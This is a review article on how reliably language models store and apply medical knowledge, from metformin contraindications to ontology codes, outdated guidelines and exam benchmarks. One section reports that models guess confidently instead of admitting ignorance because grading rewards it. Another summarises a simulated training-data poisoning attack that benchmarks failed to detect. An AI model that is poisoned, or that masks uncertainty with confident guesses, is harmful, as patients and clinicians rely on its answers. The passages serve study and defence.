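# How reliably language models store medical knowledge, and what interpretability adds to clinical validation

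## What it means for a language model to hold medical knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers train a *general-purpose model* on broad text (web pages, books, papers, computer code) and do not build it specifically for medicine. Patients still ask such models about symptoms and drugs, and clinicians use them to draft notes and suggest treatment. When a model answers without looking anything up, it relies on *stored knowledge*, the facts it can produce from its weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusted.

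The diabetes drug metformin is a good test case. In some patients with poor kidney function, it raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), requires the label to rule out its use in patients with an eGFR (an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood) below 30 mL/min/1.73 m². A condition that rules out a drug is a *contraindication*. A factual link between two medical concepts, such as the one between metformin and poor kidney function, is a *clinical association*.

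Even this small fact is complicated. Between 30 and 45, the label advises doctors not to start metformin, though a patient already taking it may sometimes continue. Until 2016 the label based its rule on the level of creatinine in the blood instead, so a current model's training text probably contains both rules.

### From a question to an answer

The model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It swaps each token for a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that list. The list at any given layer is the token's *hidden state*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state $h_i^l$ of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

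$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l).$$

The attention block, Attn, moves information between positions. If a prompt mentions metformin and later gives an eGFR of 25, attention lets the earlier word affect the hidden state at the later position. The feed-forward block, FFN, works on one position at a time. It compares the hidden state with a large set of learned patterns and adds content for each pattern that matches, which is why researchers often compare it to a memory.

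After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "metformin must not be given when eGFR is below", a model might assign 80% to "30", 10% to "45" and the rest to other tokens (these percentages are invented). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation can make "30" the most likely token, but it doesn't mark "30" as true.

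A pharmacist can look up the metformin limit in a drug database, but a language model has no single entry to look up. Training spreads what the model learns across weights that it also uses for every other topic, and where facts are stored varies between models. In the models that *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models (2023)* examined, feed-forward blocks in the lower layers added attributes to the subject's hidden state, and later steps extracted the one needed to complete the prompt. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* located facts mainly in early feed-forward blocks for GPT-type models and in early attention blocks for the Qwen family. Examining single neurons doesn't help much either, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. So anyone checking whether a model holds the metformin limit has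 to rely on inference from the model's answers or from experiments on its hidden states.

### Four things "knowing" can mean

Much of the early research counted a fact as known if the model filled in one blank correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared that habit with five definitions from philosophy and found it too loose for most of them. A model can complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version of the same sentence with Hamburg. Does it know the capital? For clinical purposes it helps to drop the single word and ask about four separate things:

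- The fact is **encoded**: the weights hold the metformin limit in a form that some context can bring out.
- The model **produces it when asked**: a plain question about the eGFR limit for metformin gets the answer 30.
- The model **produces it under every reasonable wording**, including a worried patient's, and including the question turned round (which common diabetes drug must someone with an eGFR of 25 avoid?).
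- The model **applies it to a patient**: the chart lists metformin in one place and an eGFR of 25 in another, nobody mentions a contraindication, and the output deals with it anyway.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the first three. They sampled eight answers to each question $q$ and defined $g(q)$ as the share of gradable answers that were correct. A fact counts as encoded if $g(q) > 0.5$ for *at least one* prompt that reproduces the original context, such as the Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It counts as known if $g(q) > 0.5$ for *all* of four ordinary questions, two phrasings that follow the direction of the source text and two that reverse it.

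By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from 2025, had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and still missed 11–12% when allowed to generate intermediate text ("thinking") before answering. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source, but 74% when the question reversed it. This is a small concern for clinicians, because an article about metformin starts with the drug and then covers the kidneys, while a doctor often needs to start with a patient's kidney function and work back to the drug.

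The 95–98% figure is for encyclopaedia facts and should not be assumed to apply to contraindications. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, gave five-option questions to Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters (weights). The models scored 22–27% on contraindications, where guessing gives 20%. These models are small, but multiple choice is also the easier form of the test.

"Encoded" can also be defined by a model's hidden states instead of its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used it to rank candidate answers. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 tries. Calderon's group suspects that these "hidden" facts are ordinary encoded facts that the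 right prompt would elicit, but either way, a model can store a fact and still fail to give it to the person asking.

Rephrasing a question can change a model's individual answers without changing its average accuracy. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing alone in 104 statistical tests. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost (2026)*, a study of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, also found no change in accuracy under paraphrase, but 8–23% of individual answers changed. Accuracy stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Most tests report an average, so they can miss changes that matter to individual patients. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models (2026)* describes models as "reliably wrong" when they give the same incorrect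 answer under every prompt. Wording can matter even when models don't have to rely on stored knowledge. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Wallace (2026) gave models the same expert-chosen documents each time, and the direction of the answer still shifted depending on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tests whether models can apply medical knowledge, using a case very similar to the metformin example. The patient is 68, has an eGFR of 25 and takes 1000 mg of metformin twice a day. When asked whether it is true that severe kidney impairment rules out this dose, models reliably agreed. The main task instead gave them the patient's chart and a statement that the treatment should improve blood sugar, reduce cardiovascular risk and protect the kidneys, and asked whether the chart supports the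 statement, contradicts it or does neither. Some responses identified the contraindication, but others never mentioned it. Across six models, including o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy averaged 0.918 on the direct questions and 0.25 on the main tasks. It averaged 0.04 on the group of tasks that includes the metformin case.

The 0.04 probably exaggerates the failure. One response scored as wrong answered "neutral", reasoning that metformin is not known for protecting kidneys, which is a fair reading of a strange question. The direct check is also generous, since it states the rule and asks only whether the model agrees. Even allowing for both problems, a model can endorse the rule when shown it and still discuss this patient's metformin without mentioning the rule.

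### What different clinical uses demand

To answer a *reference question*, such as a pharmacist asking for the eGFR limit, a model must give the correct fact however the user words the question. It doesn't strictly need stored knowledge, because *retrieval*, which means giving the model relevant documents when the user asks, can put the current drug label in the prompt. A pharmacist, at least, can also check the answer against the same label.

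*Drafting or summarising a record* requires a model to take its facts from the chart rather than from its stored knowledge. If the chart shows metformin and an eGFR of 25, a good summary reports both, even if the combination looks odd. The typical failures are *hallucination*, fluent output that is false or that the source does not support, and *omission*, leaving out something the case required. For the narrower task of answering questions from Finnish health records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records (2026)* reports 97.9% accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B, or about one wrong answer in 48. Most models tested had similar accuracy across two wordings.

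*Recommending care* needs everything above plus judgement about the person. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on medication reviews for 277 real patients in north-west England, with an expert clinician grading the results. The output was fully correct for 130 patients (46.9%). Of 178 failures, only 25 were factual errors. In 51, the model was overconfident where it should have sought more information. Another 53 came from misunderstanding how care is delivered in practice or from proposing an unsafe route to a sensible goal. In the other 49, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient. In one case, it recommended that a frail 80-year-old restart all four of the heart drugs they had come off nine months earlier. High exam scores are weak evidence that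 a model will avoid this kind of error, and it isn't clear that retrieval or a larger store of facts would prevent it.

### The basic measures

Normand's study also gives counts for the two most common measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true problems that a system detects. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, so its sensitivity was 100%. *Specificity* is the share of non-problems that a system correctly passes. The model passed 59 of the 71 patients in whom the clinician found no problem, so its specificity was 83.1%. Neither measure requires the model to name the right problem, so it could reach 100% sensitivity even though only 46.9% of its output was fully correct.

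A flag's usefulness also depends on how common problems are. About three in four patients in this sample had a problem. If only 50 in 1,000 did, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag all 50, plus about 160 of the other 950, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

Many systems give a score and leave someone to choose the cut-off. *AUROC* measures how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones, whatever the cut-off. Suppose a detector scores five answers for risk of error, giving 0.9 and 0.6 to the two wrong answers and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three right ones. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector catches both errors but raises one false alarm. With a cut-off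 of 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one error.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 200 answers about doses, about 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the model is badly overconfident. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and halving all five scores in the example above would leave the ranking unchanged.

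### What would justify trust, and why researchers look inside

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. People can trust a system for bad reasons, so the question that matters for care is the harder one of what error rate would justify trust, on which tasks, and how certain we must be of that rate.

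It is easy to underestimate how much evidence certainty requires. Normand's team found no missed patients among 206, but their 95% confidence interval still allows a miss rate of nearly 2%. The clinician also saw the model's output while grading, so the study would not have caught a problem that both overlooked. When the team reran the model on the same patients, its consistency implied that a new run would flag about 199 of the 206. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, showing that a system misses fewer than one problem in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive problem cases without a miss, and the result applies only to one task, one version of the model and one kind of patient.

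This is part of the appeal of *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computations as distinct from its outputs. If researchers could establish how a model reaches its answer about metformin, they might be able to say something about cases nobody has tested. They have four main tools:

- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from hidden states, for instance whether an answer is correct. It can show that the information is present, though not that the model uses it.
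- *Activation patching* tests for use. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* describes it, the researcher runs the model on one input and saves its internal states, runs it on a second input, then repeats the second run with one saved state swapped in, to see whether the output changes.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features, which people then try to label ("kidney disease", say).
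- *Steering* changes hidden states while the model runs, in order to change what it produces.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of steering with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, correctly answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

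## How medical facts enter a model and which ones are missed

A model acquires its stored knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. During training, a program feeds the model passages and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$. Suppose a passage reads "do not give metformin when eGFR is below 30" and the model, having processed everything up to "below", gives "30" a probability of 5% (an invented figure). The penalty is 3.0, and the program shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. If the probability had been 80%, the penalty would have been only 0.22 and the shift would have been smaller.

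A single weight adjustment has little lasting effect, because training on the next million passages, which are about other things, changes the same weights. But the metformin limit appears in drug labels, guidelines, textbooks and forum posts, which word it differently but all link the drug, the kidney measure and the number. Adjustments that strengthen this link add up, while those that only fit one author's phrasing mostly cancel out.

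A model is less likely to learn a fact that occurs in only one or two documents. But it still learns from thousands of passages about other drugs that a number follows "eGFR is below" and which numbers are common there. So for a rare drug, it can produce a fluent sentence with a plausible but wrong number.

### Clinical shorthand

If this account is right, models should recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested this with the shorthand clinicians use in hospital notes. Those notes are private, so most general-purpose models have to learn the shorthand from what appears on the public web.

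To build their test, MedLingo, they searched 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised US hospital records, for strings that look like abbreviations. They chose 100 of varying frequency and wrote a short question about each with help from OpenAI's o1 model. They deliberately gave little context in the questions because context can give the answer away. In an older test, CASI, a note might mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula".

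Estimating frequency took more care than a word search, since a web page containing both "CA" and "cancer" may be about California. For each abbreviation, Jia and her co-authors counted the documents containing both it and its expansion ($N_{\mathrm{cooc}}$), sampled up to 500 of them, and had GPT-4o judge how many used the abbreviation in the clinical sense. They then scaled up:

$$\hat N_{\mathrm{cooc}} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{relevant}}}{n}\times N_{\mathrm{cooc}}.$$

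If 10,000 documents contained both and 150 of 500 sampled documents were relevant, the estimate would be 3,000 relevant documents. Some documents use an abbreviation without spelling it out, so the team made a second estimate from all documents containing the abbreviation and kept the larger estimate.

An abbreviation's frequency in hospital notes is a poor guide to its frequency in public training data. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes but in only about 12 relevant documents in Dolma, a public training corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. The estimate for two other corpora, C4 and RedPajama, was zero. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS wrong. "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, is less common in the notes (1,824 appearances) but is found in about 204,000 Dolma documents. Across the 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation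 between the two counts was 0.15 (1 would be perfect agreement), which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship.

| Model | Training corpus | MedLingo | CASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan T5 11B | C4 | 38% | 37% |
| Alpaca 7B | RedPajama | 50% | 52% |
| OLMo Instruct 7B | Dolma | 54% | 53% |
| LLaMA 7B | RedPajama | 54% | 44% |
| LLaMA 13B | RedPajama | 55% | 53% |
| LLaMA 33B | RedPajama | 66% | 58% |
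| LLaMA 65B | RedPajama | 71% | 64% |
| LLaMA 3.1 Instruct 8B | undisclosed | 64% | 64% |
| LLaMA 3.3 Instruct 70B | undisclosed | 83% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 96% | not tested |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Claude's 96% suggests that the test left little room for improvement even then. The four original LLaMA models are still informative because they share a training corpus but differ in size. The larger ones needed fewer examples to learn a fact, so there is no fixed number of documents above which a fact becomes known. On CASI, the 7-billion-parameter version never expanded "AMA" correctly as "advanced maternal age", while the 65-billion version did so 94% of the time.

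Further training on medical text had mixed results. MeLLaMA 13B scored 84%, compared with 61% for its base model, but its extra training included notes from MIMIC-IV, the database that also supplied the test. OpenBioLLM 70B, which was trained on other biomedical data, scored 80%, compared with 83% for its base model.

On CASI, the correlation between estimated document count and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and corpus. This shows that models recall what is common on the web, but I don't think it isolates the effect of the documents a given model trained on. The corpora overlap heavily, and each model's accuracy tracked document counts in the other models' corpora about as well as counts in its own. Competing meanings also lower accuracy. LLaMA 7B correctly expanded "DC", which can also mean direct current, as "discharge" only 31% of the time, despite an estimated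 29,000 relevant documents.

### Codes that a model has to memorise

Medical databases replace words with codes so that computers can match records. In the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of the abnormalities seen in disease, tremor is HP:0001337. Nothing about tremor suggests that number, so a model must have stored the pair to give the right code.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked two models from 2024 for the code of each of the 18,988 HPO terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. On 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology (GO), GPT-4o got 17.8% right and Llama got 16.7%.

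In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, the average HPO term appears about 30,900 times, but the average HPO *code* appears only 1.1 times. The models had plenty of text about tremor but almost none that paired it with its code. GO codes appear 9.9 times on average, which fits the models' higher accuracy on GO codes. About 40% of HPO terms have never been used to annotate a disease, and the models found the right code for only 0.3% of those. Hier and colleagues could predict which HPO codes a model would get right, even though the errors look random to a user. They used nine features, including how often a code appears in papers, how long the term is and where it sits in the catalogue's hierarchy, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95.

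Each gene has a meaningful symbol and an arbitrary number. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) found that GPT-4o produced the right symbol for 98.7% of 600 gene names but the right number for only 8.5%. Part of the gap must come from frequency, since the symbols appeared an average of about 9,300 times in PubMed Central and the numbers about once. But someone who had never seen the symbol TP53 could also come close to guessing it from the gene's name, which gives no clue to the number.

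Recall also depends on whether the model is given the term or the code. In this study's sample, which left out codes that never appear in the literature, GPT-4o gave the right GO code for 33.3% of terms but the right term for only 17.0% of codes. For HPO, the figures were 8.8% and zero. Authors usually write the term before the code, so a model trained to predict the next token sees few examples of the reverse order. Calderon's group found a milder version of this asymmetry with Wikipedia facts.

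### What fine-tuning adds and what it destroys

Developers can try to add missing facts to a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs from each terminology, with five phrasings of each question and 20 passes through the data.

| Task | Before | After, on trained pairs | Newly correct among withheld pairs |
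|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GO term to code | 1.0% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| HPO term to code | 0.5% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Gene name to number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

When codes are arbitrary, fine-tuning mostly makes the model memorise the ones it is trained on. After fine-tuning on 600 GO codes, the model had learned almost no others. It had also lost about eight of the roughly ten codes it could previously give correctly for the 600 withheld GO terms.

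Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, followed individual facts through the same kind of training. Llama 3.1 8B had 44 GO codes right at the start and got 24 of them wrong at some point. The researchers had left most of those 24 out of the training set. The sample is small, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own drug list should probably test it on drugs that aren't on the list.

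The same study shows how a model can store a fact that its usual answer misses. In the normal test, the model always output the most probable token. The researchers then sampled 50 answers per question, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probability. For example, if the correct code has a 4% chance and a wrong one has 10%, taking the top answer gives the wrong code every time, but 50 random draws should produce the correct one about twice. Such hits are unlikely to be luck, since 50 blind guesses among HPO's nearly 19,000 codes would include the correct one less than 0.3% of the time.

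During fine-tuning, codes that had appeared at least once in the 50 draws took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, while the others took 11.4. Only 22 of the 378 withheld GO codes became correct without direct training, and these were much more likely than the rest to have appeared in the draws. This casts some doubt on the 8.2% gain for withheld gene symbols in the table above. Some of the gain may come from the model working out symbols from names, but some may be knowledge it already had that became easier to retrieve.

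None of this helps a clinician directly, because a model that gives the right answer twice in 50 tries also gives 48 wrong ones. It is also unclear how much fine-tuning helps. The two studies used the same base model and nearly the same settings, but accuracy on trained HPO codes was 21% in one and 72% in the other. For real coding work, Pericharla's group recommends looking the code up.

### Why models guess

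Rarity explains why a model lacks the right code, but not why it outputs a wrong one instead of "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, with one part for each stage of training.

The first part is a theorem about *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. It covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can supply. (An earlier paper on the same idea, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contrasts these with facts that a system can work out.) Let $s$, the singleton rate, be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Then, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

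$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N},$$

where $W$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. Take birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each, 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$. The bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

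The argument rests on an estimator due to Alan Turing, not on models forgetting what they see only once. If 20% of the butterflies in a collection belong to species caught exactly once, the chance that the next catch is a new species is also about 20%. Similarly, many facts that appear only once in the training text imply many others that never appear in it. For those missing facts, the model has learned that the answer should include a date but has no information about which date. A model that always output "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would predict its training text badly, because people there mostly do answer questions.

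The theorem fits HPO codes well, since each has thousands of plausible wrong answers. It gives no useful bound for the metformin limit. If the only plausible alternatives to 30 are 15, 45 and 60, the $2/W$ term alone is 2/3, and the bound is negative unless most of the training examples are singletons. Many clinical facts can also be partly inferred from others. For example, a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys needs a limit based on kidney function. So the theorem doesn't give an error rate for medical questions in general.

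The second part concerns what happens later. Developers could train a base model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing can only help. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

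$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only when $p>t$. With $t=0.9$, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of a dose would expect 0.6 points from guessing under ordinary marking, but −3 under this rule. The incentive is clear enough, though the argument doesn't measure how much of the false output of current models comes from it.

### False claims in the training text

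Repetition strengthens falsehoods in the same way as facts. Jia and colleagues took 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and estimated how many documents supported each. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported the vaccine claim, or 31% of those that either supported or rejected it. Most of the support for the 12 claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

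Four small general-purpose models answered two questions about each claim. When asked whether there was any evidence for the claim, they denied it in 85% of responses and supported it in 10%. When asked *how* the effect works, which assumes that it exists, they denied it in 54% and supported it in 31%. Models with extra medical training did little better, supporting 17% of claims under the first wording and 27% under the second. Each percentage for the general-purpose models is based on about 48 answers, from four models and 12 claims.

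The share of documents supporting a claim seemed to matter more than the number. Only about 330 Dolma documents backed magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66% of those that took a side, and none of the three models with public training corpora denied the claim. Both correlations were weak across all 12 claims (0.28 for the share, −0.20 for the count), so this is a hint at most. If the pattern holds, claims that experts haven't rebutted may be more of a problem than famous ones.

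An attacker could also plant false claims in the training data. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a simulation of this by Alber and colleagues (2025). When medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data, harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. In a corpus the size of Dolma, that share would be about 23 million tokens. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so those tests would have missed the attack. The same team built a filter that checked output against a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of its flags were correct.

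### Guidelines that changed after the text was written

Training text can also be wrong because it is old. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, said in 2011 that it could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2019 it concluded that they may help a little. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. For each question, they asked eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time.

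With three options, blind guessing would pick the outdated verdict a third of the time. The models also did badly against the current verdicts, so these figures are stronger evidence of weak recall in general than of good recall of old evidence. The team's search of Dolma is more informative. It found that the titles of older reviews appear there more often than those of recent ones, because older reviews have had longer to spread.

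*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that old advice persists. Each of its 721 questions about revised guidelines offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, from 2025, chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and the other two wrong answers 2.9% combined. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. A guideline published a year before that date may still be too new to appear often in the training data.

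These results also illustrate Kalai's complaint about grading. GPT-4o scored 45.0%, far below GPT-5, but it chose "I don't know" 36.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5. It picked a wrong recommendation in 9.3% of cases, compared with 17.9% for GPT-5. With a penalty of 9 points per error, both models would score below zero, but GPT-4o would score much higher than GPT-5.

Outdated advice from a model can be hard to spot because the evidence cited for it can be real, and a clinician who checks will find it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cancer cases in which an outdated staging rule leads to the wrong treatment plan, and in which a model cites evidence for outdated advice that was valid when the advice was current.

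Giving a model the new guideline helps, but the model may still not apply it in full. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but applied the revision in full in only 77.9%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B applied it in full in 58.5% of cases, and telling it to put the new evidence first raised that only to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

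Many of the incomplete answers left out a qualifier, such as which patients the new advice covers, rather than repeating the old advice. Some of these gaps are harmless. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, 61 of them also clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds of revision.

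## How accurately models recall definitions and clinical associations

Most evidence on how much language models have learned about medicine comes from multiple-choice exams, which a program can mark in minutes. The standard one is MedQA, whose questions are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient, asks about diagnosis or treatment, and offers four options. MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, is closer to a test of plain recall because each question asks for a single fact.

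### Exam scores, 2022 to 2026

Google's 2022 model Flan-PaLM answered 57.6% of MedMCQA questions correctly, and its Med-PaLM 2 reached 72.3% the following year, according to the history in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). The Med-PaLM models scored as high as 86.5% on MedQA, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) recounts.

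Neither score would stand out now. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models from six providers on four exam sets in September 2026.

| Exam set | What each question asks | Questions | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Diagnosis or treatment of one patient | 1,273 | 67.5% | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | A single medical fact | 1,000 | 58.4% | 83.8% |
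| PubMedQA | Whether a study's abstract supports a claim | 500 | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| MedBullets | A case written for exam practice | 303 | 57.4% | 89.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first on both MedQA and MedMCQA. Even the weakest model scored above 60% on MedQA, the pass mark for human candidates. The best models scored lower on MedMCQA, which tests single facts, than on MedQA, which presents patient cases. This is surprising if reasoning is harder for models than recall. The facts in MedMCQA may be more obscure, or its answer key may contain more mistakes.

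In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting on MedQA. Scores ranged from 78.3% to 96.9%. The models had no search tools, so they had to rely on stored knowledge.

At this level, MedQA can no longer rank the leading models. A score of 96.9% means 40 wrong answers out of 1,273, and sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way. A bigger problem is that 108 of the questions, flagged by Freyer's team, may refer to a picture the models never saw. The team didn't check whether each picture was necessary, but there are more than twice as many flagged questions as wrong answers. A model that scores a point or two above another may have been luckier on those questions.

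Small models still score lower than large ones, which matters to hospitals that must run a model on their own computers because they can't send patient data to an outside company. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the smaller model from each provider scored an average of 8.7 points below the larger one.

### How much the options help

Clinicians rarely get four options to choose from. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and asked for a written answer, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the official one. Accuracy fell most for Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models in the comparison trained specifically for medicine.

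Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 82.3% then implies that $k$ is 0.764, so removing the lucky guesses should lower the score by about 6 points, but it fell by 31.

Some of the remaining loss must come from answers that models can recognize but not recall. A model that fails to produce "lactic acidosis" may still pick it from a list. But some exam questions make little sense without their options ("which of the following is least likely?"), and a written answer can be medically reasonable without matching the official one. So 50.9% probably understates what these models can recall, and 82.3% overstates it.

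Models may also have seen the questions before, because copies of these exams are widely available online. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. This test of memory is imperfect because four distinctive options can reveal the topic. But the models' accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorised questions don't seem to explain the high scores.

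Memorisation matters more when the answer is an arbitrary name. Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026), in *MetaHarmonizer*, asked five models to match column headings from cancer studies to 736 standard field names used by the GDC, a public cancer database. The models got 83.0–89.7% right, but accuracy fell by 12.1 to 23.6 percentage points when the researchers replaced the field names with synonyms. Three of the five could also produce 80–100% of the official names without seeing the list. A hospital with its own private field names should expect accuracy closer to the results with synonyms.

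### False statements behind good marks

An exam mark is based on the options a model chose, but users also read its explanations. Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) assessed both the answers and the explanations in *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*. In October 2025, they gave 437 questions to four leading models of the time and asked each to pick the correct options and explain its reasoning. The questions came from a French exam for nurse anaesthetists, the European diploma in anaesthesiology and an online practice version of the diploma.

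Whenever a model lost marks on the first two exams, a pair of examiners read the answer and classified the error. They called it a hallucination if the model had understood the question but gave medical information that was false, invented or unsupported. They called it confusion if the model had misread ambiguous wording and its reasoning was otherwise medically sound. These are the results for the 219 diploma questions:

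| Model | Average mark | Questions with a hallucination | Questions with confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 18.3% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 87% | 20.1% | 26.9% |

All four models passed comfortably. They did better on the nurses' exam, scoring 91–93% and hallucinating on 11–16% of questions. The differences in hallucination rates between models were small enough to be due to chance.

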